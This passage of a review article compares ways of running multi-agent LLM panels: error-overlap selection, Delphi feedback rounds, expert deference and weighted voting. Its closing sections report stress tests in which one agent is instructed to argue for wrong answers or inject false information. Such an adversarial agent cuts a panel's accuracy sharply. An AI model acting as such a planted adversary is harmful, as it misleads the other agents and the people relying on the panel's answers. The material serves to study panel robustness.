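Limiting what the agents read worked better. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and showed it only the two responses least like its own. With Qwen3-8B, this produced 3.04 distinct outputs on the science task, more than separate drafts did. Quality was 71.5, between separate drafts and ordinary debate. A mixed panel could use the same restriction, but on factual questions the response least like an agent's own may be the worst one.

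### Choosing members by their errors

If developer names don't reliably show which models make the same errors, an operator can measure the shared errors directly. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with four open models from three families. Each model read 300 claims with accompanying evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

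Their measure corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let c be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Then

error overlap = (c − e) / (1 − e)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so e = 68%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 84% of questions, the overlap is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. An overlap of 0 means the errors coincide no more often than chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

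| Pair of models | Same family? | Error overlap | Same wrong verdict when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B | No | 0.78 | 115 of 124 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes | 0.52 | 65 of 88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B and Nemotron 3.5 30B | No | 0.52 | 109 of 132 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B | No | 0.51 | 62 of 88 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B and Nemotron 3.5 30B | No | 0.28 | 57 of 94 |

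The two most similar models came from different developers, Alibaba and Google. They were probably similar because both were cautious. The larger Qwen model called the evidence insufficient on 151 claims and the smaller one on 93. On one claim, the larger model found the evidence insufficient because a passage about the event didn't name the people involved, while the smaller one accepted the passage. The overlap might be quite different with another prompt or task, so an operator has to measure it on the kind of question the panel will answer. Chen's results on a much larger set of models also suggest that the developer matters only a little. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on one set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the other.

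Low overlap in mistakes is a bad criterion on its own, because a model's overlap can be low simply because it makes many mistakes that the others don't. The pair with the lowest overlap in the table includes Nemotron, which was right on only 99 of the 300 claims. The smaller Qwen model was right on 186, and the other two on 156 and 157.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar complication when they used a second procedure to correct a single model's verdicts. The correction added the most, 10 points, to the larger Qwen model, whose errors overlapped least with the procedure's (0.34). It added the least, 3 points, to the smaller Qwen model, whose errors overlapped most (0.65). But the less independent combination was still more accurate, because the smaller model was better to begin with. The correction raised it from 186 correct verdicts to 195, while the larger model rose from 156 to 186,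 which only matched the smaller model's uncorrected score.

A selection procedure therefore has to consider accuracy and overlap together. The stored answers make this cheap:

1. Give every candidate model the same few hundred questions with known answers, in the format the panel will use.
2. Drop the candidates that are far less accurate than the best one.
3. Compute the majority vote of every possible panel from the stored answers. Fifteen candidates form 455 panels of three, and none of them requires another model call.
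4. Test the best panel on questions that played no part in the choice. Compare it with the best single model and with a vote over repeated answers from that model.

Counting the votes of whole panels avoids the problem in the four-question example, where the pairwise correlations were the same but the votes differed. The counts are still noisy, though. With 300 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues could not reliably detect differences smaller than about four to eight points between most of their procedures. Several panels will often be too close to tell apart, and the cheapest of them is then a sensible choice.

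Others choose members with a statistical model instead. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), by Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, treats choosing an ensemble as an information theory problem. According to Chen, they use the correlations between models to derive a lower bound on the ensemble's error.

Chen tested the same kind of statistical model on the 67 models and the mathematics problems. It predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2%. The prediction was accurate for a group of two and got worse as the group grew, so estimates from pairwise correlations are more reliable for a small panel than for a pool of dozens.

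### Does mixing stop one agent from dominating?

A panel whose members share few errors can still follow one member every time. Suppose three models fail on completely different questions, so their first answers are independent, but two of them always adopt the third's answer as their final one.

Mixing could even make one model more likely to dominate. Copies of one model tend to be equally stubborn and persuasive, so no copy has a lasting advantage over the others. Different models can vary greatly in how readily they yield to others, as Shu's judges and the models that debated Reddit disputes did.

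Minegishi and colleagues' label-choosing game comes closest to a direct test. The strongest model won most often when the models differed in size, but wins were spread fairly evenly among models of similar size from different families. This suggests that using models of similar ability protects a panel from domination by one model, and that mixing developers does little by itself, at least when agents exchange labels without giving reasons.

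Mixing models can fail to spread influence when the agents have unequal roles, as the fact-checking study by Pavlíček and colleagues shows. In their second procedure, called a Tribunal, two agents quote evidence for or against a claim. An auditor then judges what each quotation establishes, without seeing what the other agents cited it to prove, and a program derives the verdict from the auditor's judgments.

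Hearings with the same auditor model had the same outcome on 85% to 95% of the claims, whichever models quoted the evidence. When the quoting agents stayed the same and the auditor changed from one size of Qwen to the other, outcomes matched on only 72% to 75% of the claims. One version used a different model family for each of the three roles. Its outcomes matched on 95% of the claims with those of a version that had the same Gemma auditor but only Qwen models quoting the evidence.

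The procedure gives the auditor this power by design, so the result is little evidence about debates among agents with equal power. But it does mean an operator can't tell from the number of developers how widely influence is spread. In a system like this, the choice of auditor matters far more than the variety among the other agents.

Heter-MAD's random assignment of models might limit dominance more than a fixed mix would. Because a different model can write each of an agent's messages, a model that rarely changes its answer can't keep arguing for it as the same agent throughout the debate. Zhang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether influence was spread more evenly.

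A proper test would compare mixed and uniform panels whose members are equally accurate. If mixing reduces dominance, agents that start out wrong should win less often in the mixed panels, and when they do win, they shouldn't mostly be the same model.

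## Does Delphi-style iteration work with AI panels?

Delphi feedback rounds make AI agents agree more, but the AI studies discussed here don't show that the rounds make a panel's answers more accurate. The evidence for improved accuracy is stronger with human experts, though the effect depends on what the feedback contains.

The method replaces open argument with private estimates and anonymous summaries, so that no agent can win simply by repeating itself.

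### The original method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes how seven experts answered a series of questionnaires, with controlled feedback in between, to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth.

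The classic procedure runs like this:

1. Each expert answers the questions privately.
2. A facilitator summarises the answers without names, usually as a median and quartiles (the limits of the middle half of the answers).
3. Experts outside the middle half defend their answers or reconsider them, as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, explains. The facilitator passes their reasons on anonymously.
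4. Everyone answers again in private, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.
5. The facilitator takes the mean or median of the final answers as the group's judgment.

### How well it works with people

In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They did better than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, again with two ties.

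Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, report that only five of the 12 studies that favored Delphi found a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those five may describe the same data. In the other seven, the advantage was inconsistent, could have been due to chance, or appeared only under certain conditions.

The feedback may not cause the improvement either. In two studies, control group members who answered again without feedback did as well as the Delphi panelists, or better.

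How well iteration works depends largely on what the feedback contains. Rowe and Wright (1996) compared people who saw the group's mean and median, people who saw the others' reasons without any averages, and people who saw no feedback. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts least but improved most, because their changes tended to be in the right direction.

Panelists also need to know different things. In one study that found no benefit, they all had the same information. In another, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on others. Copies of one model with the same briefing are more like the panelists in the first study.

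An old objection to Delphi is that it produces agreement without adding information. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. *Delphi Critique* describes Delphi's results as "manipulated group suggestion". Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, add that anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to conform, because panelists can still see the majority view and may read confidence as a sign of status.

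### How one extreme estimate spreads

Suppose five agents estimate how many days a bridge repair will take. Four of the estimates range from 20 to 26 days, and agent E's is 108. In the next round, each agent moves its estimate halfway to the figure in the feedback.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 108 | 40 | 24 |
| After feedback of the mean (40) | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 74 | 40 | 32 |
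| After feedback of the median (24) | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 66 | 32 | 24 |
| After feedback of the median and E's argument | 64 | 65 | 66 | 67 | 108 | 74 | 66 |

Showing A, B, C and D the mean pulls their estimates up toward a figure that is high only because of E's estimate. Showing them the median keeps their estimates within two days of where they started, and the median would be the same even if E had estimated 1,000 days.

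The second row also illustrates the objection about empty agreement. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from 88 days to 44 while the mean stays at 40, so the agents look more certain even though none has any new information about the bridge.

The last row shows how a written summary can restore E's influence. The mediator adds that one agent expects 108 days because the old paint contains lead, which the workers must remove first. This convinces the other four, who move halfway to 108, while E keeps its estimate. Using a median doesn't limit an agent's influence when its argument persuades most of the panel. The shift is good if the paint does contain lead, but if E made that up, E has dominated the panel.

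### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, adapted the Delphi method for AI panels that estimate risks. Each panel had five agents running on the same model, either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1. The agents differed only in their *personas*, the backgrounds and ways of reasoning described in their prompts. For example, one agent was a malware analyst and another was a compliance officer.

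In the first round, every agent read the same evidence and gave an estimate with a written rationale. An AI mediator then summarised the range of estimates, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement. It didn't name any agents or recommend a value. In the second round, each agent read the summary and confirmed or revised its estimate, with no formula for how far to move it.

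The panel's answer was the mean of the final estimates, though Lorenz and Fritz note that the median would work too. One complete run of 55 model calls with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69, whereas a three-round study with human experts typically takes three to four months.

### Tests against known answers

Lorenz and Fritz first tested whether the agents could estimate figures that are already known. They used the published success rates of AI systems on three sets of security tasks, hid one rate at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining rates and descriptions of the systems. The table gives the correlation between estimates and true rates:

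| Task set | Hidden rates | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 | Either model, without names or descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | about 0.82 |
| Cybench | 16 | 0.87 | 0.95 | near zero or negative |
| CyberGym | 12 | above 0.94 | above 0.94 | about 0.5 to 0.7 |

The BountyBench result is less impressive than it looks, because averaging the other systems' rates on the same type of task already gives 0.79. On the other two sets, the agents clearly used the descriptions.

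The models also weren't just remembering published results. In a later version of the paper, with more systems, their Cybench estimates were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points for GPT and 4.9 for Opus, compared with 18.9 and 13.4 when they had to recall the rates with no other information. Two open models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, estimated about as well as the commercial ones, and Llama 4 Maverick did slightly worse.

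But these tests didn't measure the effect of feedback, because they had only one round. The BountyBench test took 600 calls per model, one for each combination of 30 hidden rates, five agents and four versions of the evidence, which left none for a mediator or revised estimates. Adding a feedback round to the full-evidence version would have taken only 180 more calls per model (one summary and five revisions for each rate) and would have shown whether the second round improved on the first.

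### Comparison with human panels

Lorenz and Fritz used the full two-round procedure to repeat studies that asked human experts questions whose right answers are unknown. In the first of these studies, Murray and colleagues asked two human panels how likely attackers are to succeed in developing malware with help from AI models of increasing ability. GPT's estimates differed from the first human panel's by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus's by 12.8. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points.

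Lorenz and Fritz stress that GPT was closer to one human panel (5.0 points apart) than the two human panels were to each other (16.6 points apart). But that means GPT was at least 11.6 points away from the second panel, so it agreed with only one of the two groups of experts.

The second study was about ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Both AI panels came close to the nine human experts on probabilities, but not always on counts. The third was about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. These are some of the medians:

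| Quantity | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attackers, with the most capable AI (10 without AI) | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker, with the most capable AI (200 without AI) | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2050, high warming | 120 mm | about 65 mm | about 65 mm |

In the ice-sheet study, both AI medians were already about half the human median for 2050, the nearest date, although Lorenz and Fritz say that AI panels stay close to human experts on near-term questions and diverge from them on distant ones.

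### What the second round changed

In the ransomware study, agents running the same model with different personas gave first-round estimates that differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. After the mediator's summary, the average difference fell to 0.5 points, so the feedback removed about four fifths of the variation that the personas had produced.

Agents with the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. Feedback had little chance to reduce this variety because each panel ran on one model, so GPT's agents never read a summary of the views of Claude's agents. A Delphi panel that mixed models might lose this variety too.

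The choice of personas made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical "superforecasters", the malware estimates changed by 3.0 points for GPT and 1.9 for Opus.

Human experts kept more of their disagreement between rounds than Opus's agents did. On the paper's measure, the spread of estimates fell by about 25% in the human panel and by 61% among Opus's agents. The estimates from GPT's agents were so close from the start that they had little room to converge.

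The written rationales support the same conclusion. AI agents cited the panel's mean or other feedback in about half of their rationales, compared with 0.6% for human experts. Since the agents had no feedback to cite in the first round, they must have cited it in nearly all of their second-round rationales. Human experts also moved toward the group but rarely said so in their rationales.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore advise against reading the final spread as a measure of uncertainty. The spread in the first round and the differences between models are better guides.

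### An outlier that gave way

One ransomware question shows how a right answer can disappear. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, an average of $550,000 each. The question asked for the average ransom without making clear whether to count victims who paid nothing. The intended answer counted only those who pay, and the human experts read it that way. Counting everyone gives 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000.

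For the least capable AI, the five Opus agents first estimated $575,000, $175,000, $180,000, $170,000 and $170,000. Only the first agent had interpreted the question as intended. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and noted that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The first agent then cut its estimate to $275,000, reasoning that it was an outlier and should move down.

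The summary couldn't have explained the disagreement, because the Opus agents had stated which reading they used only in their private reasoning. The first agent learned only that four others disagreed with it.

Using the median wouldn't have helped, because the median of the first estimates is $175,000, even further from $550,000 than the mean. A median limits the influence of any extreme estimate, including a correct one.

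GPT's agents split four to one in the same way, but their outlier kept its estimate. It suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. At least one of them had written out its arithmetic, which may have made the cause of the split easier to spot. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten agents' first estimates fell within 6% of $550,000.

This is a single question, but it suggests that, as a precaution, each agent should give its estimate along with its interpretation of the question and the figure it started from.

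### Many personas, one model

Two earlier studies relied on personas even more heavily. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of 50 agents with 40 professional roles. *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) gave its agents randomly chosen nationalities, educational backgrounds and specialisms. Every agent in both studies ran on GPT-4o-mini.

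Judging by Lorenz and Fritz's figures, this kind of variety is weaker than the variety that comes from using different models, and feedback quickly erodes it. A larger panel doesn't necessarily make up for that. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) found in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that the size of a human group affected how often members changed their forecasts but not how much they improved.

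The Opus agent that cut its estimate followed the others after reading a neutral summary, with no forceful peer involved. This is a counterexample to Bertolotti and Mari's view that the bandwagon effect is negligible in AI panels because no agent has a stronger personality than the rest.

Barrett and colleagues tested their panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. They report that the panel's probabilities matched how often events happened better than the site's forecasts did. The comparison uses one combined forecast per question, so it doesn't show whether the later rounds helped.

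The method of combining the forecasts could itself let one agent dominate, because it gives more weight to agents whose estimates vary less from round to round. An agent whose estimates vary by one point counts ten times as much as one whose estimates vary by ten. This rewards stubbornness and penalises an agent for correcting a mistake.

### Do the instructions matter more than the structure?

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, compared Delphi with four other ways of running a discussion. Five agents with different personas, all running on GPT-4o-mini, discussed 40 short news cases. They held four separate discussions of each case, and each discussion had four stages. The methods were:

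- **Free discussion.** The agents see all the previous responses and reply as they like.
- **Nominal group technique.** The agents write down ideas independently, share them anonymously, discuss them, and draw their own conclusions in private.
- **Delphi.** A moderator compiles the answers anonymously, and the agents revise in private.
- **Policy Delphi.** The moderator sets out the positions and the reasons for each, with the aim of mapping disagreement instead of resolving it.
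- **Brainwriting.** Each agent receives one anonymous contribution, responds to it and passes the result on, so nobody sees everything.

With human groups, the nominal group technique has no clear advantage over Delphi. Rowe and Wright list two studies in which the nominal group technique did better, one in which Delphi did better, and three with no notable difference.

Jiang and colleagues ran every method except free discussion in a bare version and a full version with extra instructions. In full Delphi, the moderator had to report minority views, reasons on both sides and remaining uncertainties, and the agents were told not to treat a view as true just because it was common. The researchers then used other models to split the responses into individual claims. They scored, from 0 to 1, how far the agents made the same claims and took the same stance on them, and counted the distinct claims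 at each stage.

| Method | Shared claims, average | Shared claims, first stage → last stage | Distinct claims, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 0.371 | 0.222 → 0.501 | 13.46 |
| Nominal group, bare | 0.518 | 0.347 → 0.659 | 10.41 |
| Nominal group, full | 0.323 | 0.237 → 0.449 | 13.24 |
| Delphi, bare | 0.497 | 0.378 → 0.620 | 10.88 |
| Delphi, full | 0.275 | 0.260 → 0.285 | 14.92 |
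| Policy Delphi, bare | 0.486 | 0.357 → 0.600 | 10.62 |
| Policy Delphi, full | 0.244 | 0.245 → 0.386 | 16.53 |
| Brainwriting, bare | 0.302 | 0.362 → 0.286 | 14.31 |
| Brainwriting, full | 0.172 | 0.250 → 0.161 | 18.18 |

On average, agents in bare Delphi shared more claims than agents in free discussion (0.497 against 0.371) and made fewer distinct ones (10.88 against 13.46). But most of that difference was already present in the first stage, before the agents had read anything from one another. From the first stage to the last, sharing rose by 0.24 in bare Delphi and by 0.28 in free discussion. The opening prompts seem to explain bare Delphi's higher average more than the anonymous feedback does.

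The extra instructions had a clearer effect. In full Delphi, sharing hardly rose, and the agents made more distinct claims than in free discussion (14.92). Requiring the moderator to report minority views and the agents not to defer to the majority can apparently keep a panel from converging.

Brainwriting was the only method in which the agents' claims grew further apart, even in its basic version. Each agent reads one contribution at a time, so it never sees a majority it could join.

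A discussion that produces more distinct claims doesn't always produce better ones. Agents in full Delphi retained less of the original news report than agents in bare Delphi (0.630 against 0.750 on a scale from 0 to 1). A moderator that has to present both sides may also invent objections. The bare version's prompt forbids this, but the full version's, as printed, doesn't. The study used one model to generate the discussions and didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the extra claims were worth having.

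### The mediator's influence

Delphi takes influence away from the agents that argue most and gives some of it to the mediator. Like an aggregator, a mediator can favour some arguments over others, but it does so before the panel has decided, so the agents' apparent agreement may reflect the mediator's preferences. Bertolotti and Mari's organising agent has even more power, because it also writes the questions for the next round.

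An operator can limit this influence in several ways:

- Ordinary code, not a model, should calculate the median and the range.
- The summary should include a short reason from every agent, as Rowe and Wright recommend for human panels, because agents can reach the same figure for different reasons. Quoting the agents directly leaves the mediator less room to distort them, though their style may then reveal who wrote what.
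- The mediator should explain why an estimate is unusual, or say that it doesn't know. Reporting only that one agent is "notably higher" gives that agent a reason to conform and the others nothing to consider.

The comparison suggested for choosing a final writer also works for choosing a mediator. The operator gives two mediators the same stored first-round answers, then checks whether the revised estimates differ more between the two mediators than between two summaries by the same mediator.

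### When to stop

For human panels, Rowe and Wright suggest three rounds. In one study they cite, accuracy improved until the third round and then declined. In another, it improved until the fourth.

AI panels may need fewer rounds than human panels, since agents can converge almost completely in one revision round, as Shu's judges did. One round of feedback is therefore a sensible default, and a second is worth adding only if a test on questions with known answers shows that it helps.

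Agreement is a poor criterion for ending the rounds, because the panel whose agents copy one another most readily will reach it first. Barrett and colleagues used such a criterion, ending a question once the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

Rowe and Wright say the rounds should end when the answers stop changing, even if they are far apart. If four agents settle on 20, 22, 70 and 72 days, another round can only push them toward a figure that none of them believes. The operator should then report both groups of answers and the reasons for them, rather than the median of 46.

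## What happens when one agent is much better or much worse than the others?

Most of the safeguards push a panel toward equal influence, which is a sensible default when the agents are about equally reliable. Equal influence makes the panel less accurate when one agent is much better than the rest, but it limits the damage when one is persistently wrong. Errors by the expert therefore do more harm in a panel that defers to it.

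### When a vote does worse than its best voter

Suppose three agents choose between two options. Agent A is right 90% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right in three cases:

- All three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324).
- A and exactly one of the others are right (0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432).
- B and C are right and A is wrong (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036).

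That adds up to 79.2%, almost 11 points less than A achieves alone.

The majority vote differs from A's answer only when B and C both disagree with A. This happens on 18% of questions, and A is right on 80% of those. In debates among three commercial models, He and colleagues found that lone dissenters were right only 25.5% of the time. Whether a panel should overrule its majority therefore depends heavily on which agent dissents.

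A majority vote can beat the expert. If B and C were each right 75% of the time, the majority would be right exactly as often as A, and if they were each more accurate than that, it would be right more often than A.

### Teams that know who their expert is

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents defer to an expert on their team. Teams of four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or two of each, did three exercises that psychologists use with human groups. In two, the team ranks 15 items by their value for survival after a crash landing on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. The researchers made one agent the expert by giving it the information behind the correct ranking.

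The procedure already included some of the safeguards. Each agent first answered alone, the speaking order was random in every round, and after four rounds the agents gave separate final answers that went to a vote. In one condition, the researchers also identified the expert to the team. They told the other agents to start from the expert's ranking and change it only for a specific reason.

The table gives the total number of places by which the items were out of position, so lower is better:

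| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert was a clear help only in the third exercise. Four experts together did about as well as one, so discussion alone doesn't explain the loss, which appeared when one informed agent had to work with three uninformed ones.

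One transcript shows how this happened. The expert on the Moon exercise refused to move a portable heater up the list because the landing site was in sunlight and the spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged these points but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that made more such compromises fell further behind their expert. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the finding that larger teams also fell further behind.

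An automated search for better instructions ended with a prompt that told agents to copy the expert exactly. The prompt lowered the team's error on the Moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, which was still higher than the expert's 13.6 alone. However, a team that follows such a prompt has little reason to discuss the problem.

The researchers also split the information among all four agents, so that each was an expert on something. On the Moon exercise, these teams did even worse than teams with a single expert. On the student exercise, telling the team who knew what reduced its excess error from 66% to 17%, and results varied so much between runs that the true remaining gap could be zero.

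**Harder questions and stronger models.** Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, some as strong as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Discussion | Best member alone | Discussion, best agent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% |
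| SimpleQA | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| MATH-500 | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% |

The teams did better than the paper's summary suggests. Teams with an identified expert fell about 4% to 24% short of an ideal team, which would follow an agent with the right answer whenever it had one. Pappu and colleagues give a shortfall of 6.3% to 41.1% for such teams, but those figures come from teams whose expert wasn't identified. Compared with the best single model, ordinary discussion was at most two points worse on four benchmarks and 10.5 points worse on the fifth.

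Discussion also beat the vote on all five, which it rarely does with copies of one model. A strong agent can persuade weaker ones in a discussion, but in a vote it is only one of four. Some of the gain may come from giving the agents more attempts, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no control in which they reconsidered alone.

The last column relies on knowing the right answers, which no operator does. When at least one agent answered a question correctly, the researchers named a correct agent as the most expert for that question.

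Weaker members lower a group's accuracy less when the models are closer in ability. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, ran debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which alone answered 66.5% and 62.9% of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Three Qwen agents debating together scored 72.1%. Replacing one with Llama raised the score to 73.0%, and replacing two lowered it to 70.4%.

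### Does anonymity hide the expert?

In an appendix to *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi and colleagues measured how often their Qwen-7B agents, which had different roles, switched to the answer of the "doctor" or the general "assistant" on medical questions. Anonymisation lowered the rate by a third for both, from 52.2% to 34.8% for the doctor and from 64.3% to 42.9% for the assistant, so it didn't reduce the expert's influence more than the assistant's.

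But the doctor had no more expertise than the assistant, since each was right about 80% of the time, and agents followed the doctor less often even with labels. The standard prompt identifies peers only by number, so the agents may not have known which one was the doctor. The sample may also have been tiny, since 12 switches in 23 disagreements and 9 in 14 would give exactly the labelled rates.

It is therefore still unclear whether anonymity hurts a panel with a real expert. The ranking exercises suggest the loss might often be small, since the teams there made little use of knowing who the expert was.

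### Passing on competence without names

Agents can remain anonymous to one another while the program that runs the panel tracks which agents are reliable, which it can estimate from past accuracy, confidence or evidence.

**Past accuracy.** For independent votes between two options, the best weight for an agent that is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

In the opening example, A gets a weight of 2.20, and B and C get 0.41 each. B and C can no longer outvote A, so the panel is right 90% of the time, the same as A alone.

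A weighted vote can also be more accurate than the expert alone. Suppose the other members are four agents that are each right 70% of the time and each have a weight of 0.85. The panel then follows the expert unless all four others agree on the opposite answer, and it is right 91.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the expert and 89.0% for a plain vote. The weights don't have to be precise, because this rule remains the best one as long as the expert's true accuracy is between about 85% and 96%. If the four are copies of one model, though, their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

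*Remember and Reweight* (2026) uses agents' past accuracy during the debate instead of at the vote. Each agent retrieves similar earlier debates and checks how often a peer's answers were right in them. The peer's response gets a high-confidence mark if that record is good enough, and no mark if it is inconclusive. The paper proves that such weighting can reduce the majority's influence in its mathematical model. This approach suits panels whose best member changes from question to question, but the marks have to come from real results. Batra and colleagues found that small models also trusted peers whose good records were invented.

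Tests of weighted voting show small gains so far. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a weighted vote scored 54.04% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority. If the test used the standard set of 198 questions, the difference is three answers. The weights also depended on how agents took part in the debate, so this wasn't a test of weighting votes by past accuracy.

A group can weight each agent's answer by the agent's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two methods that do this. ReConcile adjusts each agent's confidence score, adds up the scores for each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total. DebUnc attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message, so that the other agents can discount doubtful messages before they vote.

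The adjustment matters because most models are overconfident. If an agent is right on only 60% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, the program can replace 95 with 60. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) tested such a correction in debates between GPT-4o-mini and a Phi model. On MMLU, accuracy was 83.5% with corrected confidence scores and 80.1% with raw ones. In other settings, leaving out the correction made little difference or helped slightly.

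Correcting agents' reported confidence cannot help if right and wrong answers come with the same confidence. In one of the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1 out of 100 and were right 14.4% of the time. A program can correct that overconfidence, but the average confidence of Qwen agents differed by only 1.6 points between right and wrong answers, so a program could barely use it to tell them apart.

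*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 53.5% of the time in the first round and 60.6% in the second, where chance is 50%. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, less often than answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 (62.9%).

If agents attach evidence to their claims, a reader can check a calculation or quotation without knowing who supplied it. This also works for a new agent with no track record. But the evidence has to remain available throughout the discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) distributed the important facts about an issue among several agents and tracked them across rounds. The agents lost up to 72% of the facts during discussion, and a single malicious agent could add false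 information to what was left. A program could prevent the loss by storing each piece of evidence separately and showing it again in every round.

None of these studies tests whether attached evidence helps weak agents follow a strong one. The Moon exercise is a reason for caution, because the other agent proposed a compromise even after the expert explained why the heater mattered less.

Another option is to show each agent only one peer at a time, as brainwriting does, so that a majority can't outweigh a lone expert. Mansuri and colleagues derived that this removes the critical withholding rate in their mathematical model, but they didn't test it on language models.

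### When one agent argues for wrong answers

Giving more weight to a trusted agent makes the panel more vulnerable if someone takes control of that agent. If A in the opening example were made to always vote for the wrong option, the weighted panel would be wrong every time. A plain majority would still be right whenever B and C are both right, which happens 36% of the time.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, measured how one bad member affects the rest of a panel. They ran simultaneous debates among three agents on 262 hard mathematics problems, three times each. One panel had three Llama-3.1-70B agents. In the other two panels, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b replaced one Llama agent, as an honest participant in one and with instructions to argue for a wrong answer in the other.

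The table covers only honest agents. The middle columns show what share of their answers changed in the first revision round:

| Panel | Changed to the right answer | Changed to a wrong answer | Right after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama agents | 1.3% | 11.0% | 42% |
| Two Llama agents, honest gpt-oss | 27.3% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Two Llama agents, adversarial gpt-oss | 4.4% | 39.8% | 22% |

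Nilayam and colleagues emphasise the share of answer changes that were harmful, which fell from 89% to 35% with an honest newcomer and returned to 90% with an adversarial one. They count every change that ends in a wrong answer as harmful, even if the previous answer was also wrong. The share fell with the honest newcomer because corrections became about twenty times as common, not because harmful changes became rarer.

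The gain may have little to do with mixing model families. The newcomer is a reasoning model and very probably much better at mathematics than Llama-3.1-70B. The study did not test an equally strong newcomer from Llama's family. With GPT-4.1 agents, the harmful share fell only from 74% to 59%. Either way, the weaker agents benefited from a stronger peer far more than the teams in the ranking exercises did. Agents can check a mathematical solution step by step, but a ranking of survival gear is much harder to check.

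Final accuracy was 71% with the honest newcomer and 22% with the adversarial one, a difference of 49 points. The original panel's accuracy was 42%, so the honest newcomer raised it by 29 points and the adversarial one lowered it by 20.
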